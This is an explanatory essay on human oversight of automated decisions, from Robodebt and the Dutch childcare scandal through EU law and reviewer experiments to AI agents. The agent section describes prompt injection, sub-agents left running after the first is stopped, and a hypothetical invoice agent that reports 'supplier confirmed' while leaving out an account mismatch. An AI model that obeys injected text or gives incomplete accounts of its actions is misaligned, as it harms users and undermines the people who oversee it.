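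The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation into six people connected with the scheme, describes the calculation. The software divided a person's annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared this average with what the person had declared for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the software treated the difference as undeclared income unless the person could show otherwise.

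For example, a student might receive $500 a fortnight in benefits from July to December, when she has no earnings and truthfully declares none. In January she starts a job at $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. By the end of June, when the Australian tax year closes, she has earned 13 × $2,000 = $26,000. The software spreads this evenly over the year, so it attributes $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no job.

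Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. By the software's calculation, she should have received $450 less in each of those fortnights and therefore owes 13 × $450 = $5,850. The scheme's 10% penalty raises this to $6,435. She actually owes nothing, although every figure that went into the calculation was correct.

In *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford points out that averaging was especially unreliable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. An exact starting date from the employer would have protected the student in the example, because the software averaged income over whatever period the employer gave. But employers only had to give the tax year.

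In July 2023 a royal commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes reported on the scheme. According to the report's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government had compared tax and benefit records for years, but only to find cases worth investigating. Each year officers reviewed about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details.

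The new scheme was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years. At the old rate, the officers would have taken about 43 years to get through them. By late 2016 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, was sending 20,000 notices a week. The department's promised savings depended on keeping its staff out of the process.

Recipients now had to do the work that officers had done. Anyone who disputed an average had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters to make people respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. The department averaged the income of those who did not and raised a debt against them.

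People could be harmed by answering honestly. The website showed them an employer's name and the amount they had earned, and asked them to confirm it. The student would say yes, because she did earn $26,000 that year, and the website would not warn her that the software was about to average it. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

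### What people knew about Robodebt

The error was simple enough that anyone with the figures could have found it with a pocket calculator. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks it is a stretch even to call the scheme automated decision-making. He says it did little more than automate an existing comparison of records and remove the people who used to investigate.

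Critics identified the problem within months. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, told the responsible minister in a letter that averaging was producing false debts. Newspapers reported many such cases that Christmas, and one reported a young man's suicide. Whiteford gave a warning in 2017, though he told ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that". The government continued averaging until November 2019.

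Officials concealed the legal problem. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said that the scheme would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said that no legislation was necessary.

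The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme in 2017. Officials gave him a new and more favourable legal opinion. When he pressed for earlier advice, they gave him the 2014 opinion and falsely claimed that the scheme had changed since then. He reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers quoted him against their critics from then on.

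Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some of them won because an average can't prove what somebody earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the decisions. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, so other claimants couldn't easily use them. The tribunal was what Bovens calls a forum and could pass judgement, but it could rule on only one debt at a time while the department applied the averaging rule to everyone.

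Two Federal Court cases forced the government to get advice from its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, who said in September 2019 that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people. Carney counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, some of whom presumably never paid, and puts the total repaid or written off at $1.751 billion. In June 2026 a court approved a further $475 million in compensation.

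The royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found dishonesty and collusion to conceal its lack of a legal basis. Individual accountability came later and was limited. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. One had intentionally misled another department during preparation of the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four people of corruption, including Scott Morrison, who approved the scheme's development as a minister and later became prime minister. It referred nobody for prosecution because the admissible evidence was too weak.

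### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk classification model that the Dutch tax authorities used from 2013. The model scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be inaccurate, and it kept learning while in use. Applications with high scores went to an official for review.

One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021), Amnesty's researchers concluded that people of other nationalities received higher risk scores as a result.

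Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that most were from low-income families and that people from ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. One mother told the journalist Melissa Heikkila about a nine-year ordeal that included depression and burnout, and said her son sometimes went to school with a hole in his shoe. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

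Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the model a small but important part of the affair. Much of the damage came from a harsh reading of the law, which officials applied and the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. If a parent received €10,000 in a year and could not prove that she had paid €200 of her own share of the childcare costs, she could lose her right to the whole €10,000. Investigators also stopped payments to entire groups of families because they suspected the families' childcare agency. The model helped choose which families faced this treatment but did not set the penalty.

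The officials responsible for the model knew that it used citizenship as an input. They could have compared the scores of Dutch and foreign applicants, but they could not have determined from the model why it ranked one family above another. The official who reviewed a flagged application saw the paperwork and knew that the score was high, but received no reasons for it. The reviewer therefore had grounds to expect a mistake but did not know where to look, so a missing receipt would seem to confirm the score.

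The parents had the least information. They did not know that a model had scored them, and when some obtained their files in 2019, officials had blacked out many pages.

In the Netherlands a person reviewed cases, whereas in Australia the software could raise a debt without anyone checking it. Dutch reviewers could cite an independent ground for their decisions, such as a missing receipt. Parents could dispute that the receipt was missing, but they could not contest the suspicion that had led someone to look for it.

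### What publishing code or explanations would have changed

If the Australian government had published its averaging rule in early 2015, the scheme might never have started. The royal commission observed that legalising it would have meant changing the basis of people's benefits years after they had received them, and that this would have met opposition in parliament and among the public. By 2017, publishing the code would have added little, because critics already understood the rule. Publishing the 2014 legal advice or the tribunal's rulings would have damaged the scheme much more.

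An explanation in each letter would have helped more than seeing the code. If the student had read "we have assumed that you earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year", she could have replied at once that she had no job until January. She would still have had to prove it, and the explanation would not have helped people whose letters went to an old address. Those people needed the department to go back to asking employers before it raised a debt.

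The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a plain-language explanation of any automated process on the department's website, a clear path to review, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant rulings. Carney judges that the reforms as they stand would still leave the workings of a future scheme secret. The courts stopped Robodebt because it was illegal, not because it was inaccurate. Carney doubts that, under the old safeguards, anything short of a change of government would have ended a lawful scheme that was just as wrong.

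In the Dutch case, the most revealing document would have been a list of the model's inputs. A reader with no programming knowledge could have asked why citizenship was on it. The list would not have shown how much citizenship affected the model's output, or whether another input, such as postcode, was acting as a proxy for it. The source code of a learned model would not have shown this either, because it mainly describes how the model learns, not what it has learned.

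Journalists at Lighthouse Reports later tested a different Dutch system, which scored welfare recipients in Rotterdam. They needed the trained model and data as well as the source code, and obtained them after records requests and months of negotiation. Their experiments showed that the system systematically cast suspicion on vulnerable groups. The tax authorities could have run similar experiments on their own model at any time.

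Giving the reviewing officials reasons for each score might have helped them, if only by showing that a family's nationality had counted against it. A conscientious official might then have discounted the score, though a prejudiced one might have trusted it more. The parent with the missing receipt would have gained less, because she would still have owed the office €10,000 even if she had learned exactly why it opened her file.

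## From 2018: Laws require human oversight, and studies test it

European law restricted fully automated decisions while the Dutch model was scoring parents. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

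In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) called this right a prohibition in principle, which binds a company even if nobody invokes it. A company may still let software decide if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to get a human to step in, give their own point of view and contest the decision. So a bank may be able to refuse a loan automatically, provided somebody will review the refusal afterwards if the applicant objects.

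Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an applicant loses its protections if a person takes part in the decision. A company therefore has a reason to make an employee click "confirm" at the end of the process.

European data protection authorities foresaw this in their 2018 guidelines, which *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) quotes. Under the guidelines, an employee who routinely applies the machine's decisions without influencing them does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. But an applicant can hardly tell whether the reviewer does more than sign. If a loan officer agrees with the software 500 times in a row, the refusal letters would look the same whether the software was right every time or the officer never opened a file.

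### When a score is a decision

In the CJEU's case, a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

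OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse in October 2018, and the commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020. She went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU answered on 7 December 2023, more than five years after her complaint.

The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and the judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result. For the effect on the applicant, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low.

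They also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it, because banks generally don't have that information. OQ would be sent back and forth between them, like the supplier whom the company and the software firm kept referring to each other.

The ruling makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a human one by having an employee sign it. The court looked at how banks used the score and gave no weight to the fact that a bank employee had formally made the decision. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the result depends on a finding of fact about how closely banks follow the score. The judges did not set a percentage. A bank that rejects 97% of people with low scores is presumably covered, but it is unclear whether one that rejects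 60% is, and applicants have no way to find out which kind of bank they are dealing with.

The ruling also makes the agency responsible for explanation and review. This makes sense when SCHUFA's files contain an error. But nobody at SCHUFA can grant the loan, so an applicant whose data are correct but whose circumstances are unusual still needs someone at the bank to review the case.

In February 2025 the same court ruled in the case of an Austrian customer who had been refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the procedure had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the scoring firm claims a trade secret, it must show the material to an authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

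The Dutch parents would probably have gained little from the SCHUFA ruling, because a score that leads to an investigation does not determine the outcome as clearly as one that leads to a refusal.

The text of Article 22 has not changed between 2018 and December 2026, although the European Commission has proposed amending it as part of a wider simplification of digital law. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, an early compromise among member states appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on the package, which they agreed on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will start once its members have agreed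 their own position.

### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

Article 22 mostly concerns whether a person takes part. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also covers what that person must be able to do. Its Article 14 sets these requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for deciding who gets public benefits, credit or a job, and safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. The act does not cover military systems such as the Patriot.

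The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which requires suppliers to design their systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Suppose a benefits office buys software that recommends whether to accept each claim, and assigns a caseworker to oversee it.

The caseworker must be able to understand what the software can and can't do. If it handles seasonal workers' claims badly, she needs to know that before she reviews one. She must also be able to interpret its output correctly. A risk score of 80 could mean an 80% chance that the claim is wrong, or only that the claim looks riskier than 80% of the others, and a caseworker who confuses the two may refuse many honest people.

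She must be able to monitor the system well enough to notice problems, such as refusals doubling overnight. She must also be able to stay aware of her own possible automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

The overseer must be free, in any particular case, not to use the software or to override or reverse its output. She must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. An engineer can usually say what a safe state is for a lift, but defining one for a benefits system takes some thought, because stopping every payment could leave thousands of people without rent money.

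At least two competent people must also separately confirm any match from a system that identifies people remotely, for example from their faces, before anyone acts on it. But lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas can do great harm.

These duties cover the overseer's knowledge and power, but Article 14 does much less to ensure that the overseer has enough time. It sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload, and it requires the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". An office could give its caseworker good training, a clear screen and a working stop button, but allow only 29 seconds per claim.

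*Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a related criticism, arguing that the act focuses on the supplier and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Another article of the act does require the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A duty about awareness would still be hard to enforce, because after a wrongful refusal an inspector can check whether the screen displayed a warning about over-reliance, but not whether the caseworker had it in mind.

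Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it a few days beforehand because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as benefits, credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

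Systems already on the market by then are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. The exemption also covers copies of the same model sold later, so a company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to new customers for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030. The same regulation softened a general duty to train staff who use AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

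### What adding a person is supposed to fix

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues ask whether the appearance of human involvement in a decision matters, apart from whether a person is actually involved. They count a person as in the loop only if that person has meaningful discretion over particular cases, which excludes programmers who wrote the software years earlier. Combining actual and apparent involvement, each either present or absent, gives four possibilities.

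| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person seems to be involved** | "Manifest humanity": a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of imaging software | "Skeuomorphic humanity": a customer takes a chatbot for an employee |
| **No person seems to be involved** | "Faux automation": a remote driver steers a robot that seems to steer itself | "Full automation": a machine draws lottery numbers |

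"Skeuomorphic" describes a new object that imitates the look of an old one, such as an electric candle. The caseworker who signs every refusal unread is in the same category as the chatbot, even though she is a real person. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that a mismatch between apparent and actual human involvement, in either direction, confuses the people affected and deprives them of a meaningful chance to contest the result. A claimant who believes that a caseworker has weighed her file may see no point in asking for another review. Voters also can't debate whether to automate benefits decisions if they think officials still make them.

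Lawmakers may also expect too much of a reviewer who really does try. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that software is bad at something, such as handling unusual cases, so they add a person who is good at it and assume the pair will have the strengths of both. But working with a machine changes how people behave, as it did for Bainbridge's plant operators, so the pair can have weaknesses that neither had alone.

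The three law professors disagree about how far to trust algorithms in general, which makes their agreement on this more telling. They recommend that regulators decide what the person is for. The person's job might be to correct errors, give reasons, treat the claimant with dignity, take responsibility, slow the process down, or help people deal with the system. A caseworker with 29 seconds will be poor at finding errors but might be excellent at explaining a refusal to someone on the telephone. If a law just requires "a human", the office may hire for one of these jobs and tell the public it has filled another. Crootof and colleagues cite the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example to avoid. They find better models in the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where regulators deal with the equipment, the staff and the organisation together.

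In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and tested such laws against the evidence. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by software, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require the official's contribution to be meaningful.

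Green's first finding was that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He drew on existing research showing that people often fail to spot bad algorithmic advice and sometimes override good advice for bad reasons. His second finding was that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial software. Officials can answer criticism by pointing to the human reviewer, and can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

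The second finding is more an interpretation than a measurement, since nobody knows which systems governments would have rejected if they couldn't promise human review. But it leads to a sensible proposal from Green, who would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its reviewers can do their job. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the system.

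### Experiments on reviewers

Green's proposal assumes that researchers can measure how well reviewers do, and they have done so in several fields. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

When the AI's suggestion was correct, the radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time, regardless of experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%, even though wrong suggestions were common, making up nearly a third of those after the first 10.

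Article 14 seems to rely on training in AI to help human overseers. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of such training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. Half of them received sound advice throughout and scored 85% on average. The others, who received advice with errors the researchers had planted in three of the six cases, averaged 73%.

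The errors affected only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average. No group worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from missing out on good advice rather than from following bad advice. Even so, the doctors knew about the danger in general but often failed to recognise it in individual cases.

Reviewers may find discrimination even harder to spot than a single mistake. In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, according to results published in 2025. Interviews showed that participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. They also lacked guidance on when to override the AI, which is a much easier problem to fix.

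The effort required to object also affects oversight. In another 2025 experiment, Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI's labels. Some had to supply a correction whenever they flagged a mistake, and this made them more likely to accept wrong labels. Similarly, in many offices a caseworker can approve a recommendation with one click but has to write a justification to reject it.

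Human involvement sometimes improves decisions. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 analysis. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but the results depended on which one was better. In a task on identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In a task on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The people identifying birds knew enough to judge when to rely on the AI. Those reading hotel reviews were only slightly better than chance, and their involvement lowered the AI's accuracy.

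In a 2023 study, Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong ran similar tasks with 225 participants and told some of them which kinds of cases the AI tended to get wrong. This could improve the joint result of person and AI, partly because it helped people find the failures. Such information is much more specific than a general warning about automation bias, and closer to what Article 14 means by understanding a system's limitations.

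Some of the best evidence for oversight comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computer's risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave them wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault and overriding some scores required a supervisor's permission.

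A 2022 study of the same hotline by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that if the tool had decided alone, the gap between the county's investigation rates for reports about Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. The 20-point gap is hypothetical, since the tool never decided alone, and a smaller gap does not prove that each decision was more accurate.

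The hotline staff could hear or read what the caller had reported, so they had information that did not come from the software. The lender in the SCHUFA case generally lacked such information, and a loan officer who sees only a score has nothing to check it against.

### A thousand benefit decisions

A reviewer will object to some correct decisions, so an office needs to know how often she does this as well as what share of errors she catches. Signal detection theory covers both. Engineers developed it for radar operators, who had to tell aircraft from noise on a screen, and Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker have applied it to the oversight of AI.

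Suppose software makes 1,000 benefit decisions, 10 of them wrong. A caseworker reviews them all, catches 70% of the errors, and objects to 5% of the correct decisions.

| | She objects | She approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong decisions** | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| **Sound decisions** | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |
| **Total** | about 57 | about 943 | 1,000 |

She raises about 57 objections, of which 7 are right, or roughly one in eight. She judges both kinds of case fairly well, but sound decisions outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on the sound ones produces most of her objections.

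If her objections automatically reverse the software's decisions, the number of wrong decisions rises from 10 to 53, made up of the 3 she missed and the 50 correct ones she reversed. At these rates, and if every mistake is equally bad, letting her overrule the software reduces the number of mistakes only when the software is wrong more than about once in 15 decisions. It could still be worthwhile if missing an error does over seven times as much harm as reversing a correct decision. It works much better to send her 57 objections to a colleague who has time to investigate. The colleague reads 57 files instead of 1,000, and 7 of them contain a real mistake.

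The theory distinguishes between her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell wrong decisions from sound ones, and her threshold, which is how readily she objects. A standard measure of sensitivity, d′, converts the two rates into positions on a bell curve and takes the distance between them. For rates of 70% and 5%, the distance is 0.52 + 1.65, or about 2.17.

Suppose a newspaper reports a scandal and her manager tells her to object whenever she is in doubt. This lowers her threshold but doesn't make her better at judging claims. If she now objects to 20% of the sound decisions, the same d′ implies that she catches about 91% of the errors. She finds 9 errors instead of 7, but she also makes nearly 200 false objections instead of 50, so only about one objection in 23 is right. To catch more errors without making so many false objections, she needs higher sensitivity, which might come from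 more time, the claimant's own account, or a list of the software's known weaknesses.

The caseworker may also catch fewer than 70% of errors, because people find rare things harder to spot. The monitoring experiments of the 1990s had already suggested this. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching pictures for a particular kind of object missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. In the studies with radiologists and doctors, between a quarter and a half of the advice was wrong, whereas only one in 100 of the caseworker's files contains an error. If seven out of eight of her objections turn out to be mistaken, her colleagues may also teach her to stop raising objections.

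A benefits office can measure how well its caseworkers catch faulty decisions, much as airports test screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. The office could plant 10 faulty decisions among each month's files, count how many the caseworker finds, and remove them all before they reach a claimant. Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires such a test.

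## From 2023: AI agents that carry out long tasks alone

Since 2023, programmers have built many AI agents on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A benefits caseworker reviews one decision at a time, but one of these agents may take dozens of steps, each dependent on earlier ones, before anyone sees a result.

A language model alone can only produce text. Software called scaffolding gives it tools and a memory and turns some of its text into actions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, AutoGPT, which took a broad goal and repeatedly had the model write reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action.

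### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a manager tells the invoice agent to pay every invoice due this week, and one of them is the €4,800 packaging invoice with the new account number.

First, the scaffolding puts together a text for the model. It contains the manager's one-line request, standing instructions from the firm that built the agent, a list of tools and perhaps notes from earlier weeks. The manager may never see anything in it except the request.

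The model then writes a plan to open the mailbox, read each invoice, match it to a supplier and pay it. The manager can check the plan if the product displays it, but can't tell from "match it to a supplier" what will happen if the name matches but the account number doesn't.

The model then makes a tool call. It writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in the details, and the scaffolding carries it out. Here the tool searches the company's records for the packaging firm. The screen may show only "searching suppliers", so the manager can't tell that the search used the name and ignored the account number. Mitchell and colleagues warn that models sometimes call a real tool with the wrong details, or a tool that doesn't exist.

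The scaffolding adds the search result to the text, and the model continues from there. The manager hasn't seen the supplier's record, so if the model writes "supplier confirmed", the manager doesn't know what the model left out. The text may also include words from outsiders. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions to the agent in a document or web page that it will read.

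The model now chooses another action or ends the task. Nobody has fixed the number of steps in advance, and an early mistake can lead to later ones. Once "supplier confirmed" is in the text, updating the account number and sending the money look like routine steps. By the time the manager reads a summary listing 42 paid invoices, the agent has already sent the €4,800.

The agent may also hand part of the work to other agents. One might read the invoices and tell a second which to pay, without mentioning that it matched the packaging firm only by name. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that no method existed for determining when an agent had created another. Stopping the first agent may therefore leave others running without the manager's knowledge.

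Other parties may not see everything the agent did either. The bank sees a payment request but not the search that led to it. The company that runs the agent can see its inputs and outputs, but may have promised customers not to keep records. The model's developer may see only fragments of the task. Anthropic says in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it has no reliable way to tell which requests from its business customers belong to the same task.

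### Identifiers, monitors and logs

Chan and colleagues examine three ways to find out where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They want more research into the drawbacks of these measures before anyone makes them compulsory.

An agent identifier marks an action as the work of an agent. A request for a bank transfer could carry a label identifying the agent that sent it. The label could link to an "agent card" listing the agent's user, developer, tools and safety test results. The bank might refuse requests from agents that don't meet its security standards. If people reported a scam, a regulator could trace the label to the company running the agent and ask it to investigate or shut the agent down.

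An identifier helps establish who is behind a payment, but not why the agent made it. A detailed card takes effort to compile and check, and it may reveal the user's identity and business to everyone who can read it.

In real-time monitoring, software examines an agent's actions as they happen and flags or blocks some of them. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on sending customer data outside the company. It can also compare agents. For example, several companies' agents may be colluding if their prices rise and fall together, even if each price looks normal by itself.

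Monitoring can intrude fairly little on privacy because nobody has to store what the agent did. A messaging service can likewise delete an abusive message without keeping a copy of the conversation. But monitoring software must decide immediately, so it will miss harm that becomes visible only after months. It also makes mistakes, and someone has to handle users' requests for a human to review a blocked action.

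Activity logs can help reveal harm that emerges slowly. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them, hires some and then assesses how they perform. Any bias might be apparent only across many applicants, or even many companies, so investigators would need records covering a long period.

Logs are probably the most intrusive of the three. If an agent handles somebody's letters, purchases and appointments, its log records much of that person's life. Many business customers therefore want a service that keeps no logs. Google's version in 2024 kept them for only 72 hours, which would be too short to reveal the €15 handling charge that a supplier adds to 2,000 invoices. One compromise is to give most people only summary statistics and release identifiable records when somebody shows a compelling need.

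All three measures are easiest to apply when one company runs the agent as a service for others. A firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers has no such company in between.

### What developers disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They asked eight safety questions about each agent and found no public information for 135 of the 240 questions (56%). This share was highest for agents that automate business processes (66%) and lowest for chat products (44%).

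Developers disclosed no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing was available for 23. Only four had a published safety report about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A report on the underlying model is a poor substitute, because much of the danger comes from what the scaffolding connects the model to. For example, a model with access to a bank account can do far more damage than the same model in a chat window.

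The index also indicates how common Chan and colleagues' measures are. Seven of the 30 agents had stable public details that websites could use to recognise them, and one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests cryptographically. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documentation that people were told by default that they were dealing with AI. Ten agents gave users a detailed record of actions along with the model's reasoning. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached their limit.

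Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that acted autonomously had none. On some business platforms, users can't stop one agent without stopping them all, so the manager would have to halt all the week's payments to prevent a single payment. The AI Act's rule about stop buttons will probably not cover most office agents, because they are unlikely to count as high-risk.

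These figures describe what outsiders can find out. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and some developers may do careful safety work they don't publish. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. A business choosing an agent would have to use much the same public information, unless it was important enough to demand more.

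### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) divide systems into five levels of autonomy. They argue that the risks to people grow as people give up control, and that developers should stop short of full autonomy.

| Type of system | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything the program does |
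| Router | Which path the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what details | Which functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which actions to take, in what order, and when to stop | Which actions are available |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing |

"Fully autonomous" here means able to write and run code beyond the limits people have set. The definition doesn't depend on whether a person approves the agent's actions or could stop them in time. An invoice agent with five fixed tools would only reach the fourth level, even if it paid each invoice in two seconds with nobody watching. An agent that writes its own code could be at the fifth level even if a programmer approves every command.

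The paper examines how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as efficiency, privacy and safety. The effect on efficiency is mixed, since an accurate agent saves time, but people must find and fix the errors of an inaccurate one. The paper finds that risks to privacy, safety and security rise with autonomy. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes new code may create a security gap they did not foresee. Actions that are safe individually may also be harmful in combination.

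The paper's main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered the mistake. This is good evidence for keeping people involved in decisions about nuclear war. But the people in 1980 could check other warning systems, whereas the clerk may have only the agent's own report.

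Supporters of full autonomy say that it could compensate for human error and irrationality. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, which might be fully autonomous, would help to solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control over any such system, and they see no clear benefit in giving it all up. They based this view on a review of research, product descriptions, surveys and news reports, and did not measure how much harm agents cause at each level of autonomy. They also did not estimate how much time and staff human control would require, although these demands are the main reason companies want to do without it.

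Many programmers now use agents every day to write and run code. The table's wording puts these products at the top level, but under the paper's definition, whether they belong there depends on how well the limits around them hold. Some of those limits are technical, such as an isolated environment that keeps the code from affecting anything outside it. For much of the time since 2023, the limits have also included approval by a person.

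### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Two of the four authors returned to the subject in 2026 with Samir Passi, a researcher at Data & Society. Mitchell and colleagues now argue that supervising agents damages the abilities it requires. Besides approval fatigue, they say that overseers gradually lose skills because they do less of the underlying work, which leaves their later approvals worse informed.

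Training could reinforce this. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and use it to improve the next version. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce more of it. This could happen even if the developers meant well.

The evidence from work with agents is mostly about the shortcuts overseers take. In one study that the paper cites, experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests. They grew distant from the code they were supposed to review and had trouble fixing even simple problems. Other programmers have written that the approvals are tedious. This evidence shows that overseers can lose touch with the work, but not that their skills have declined.

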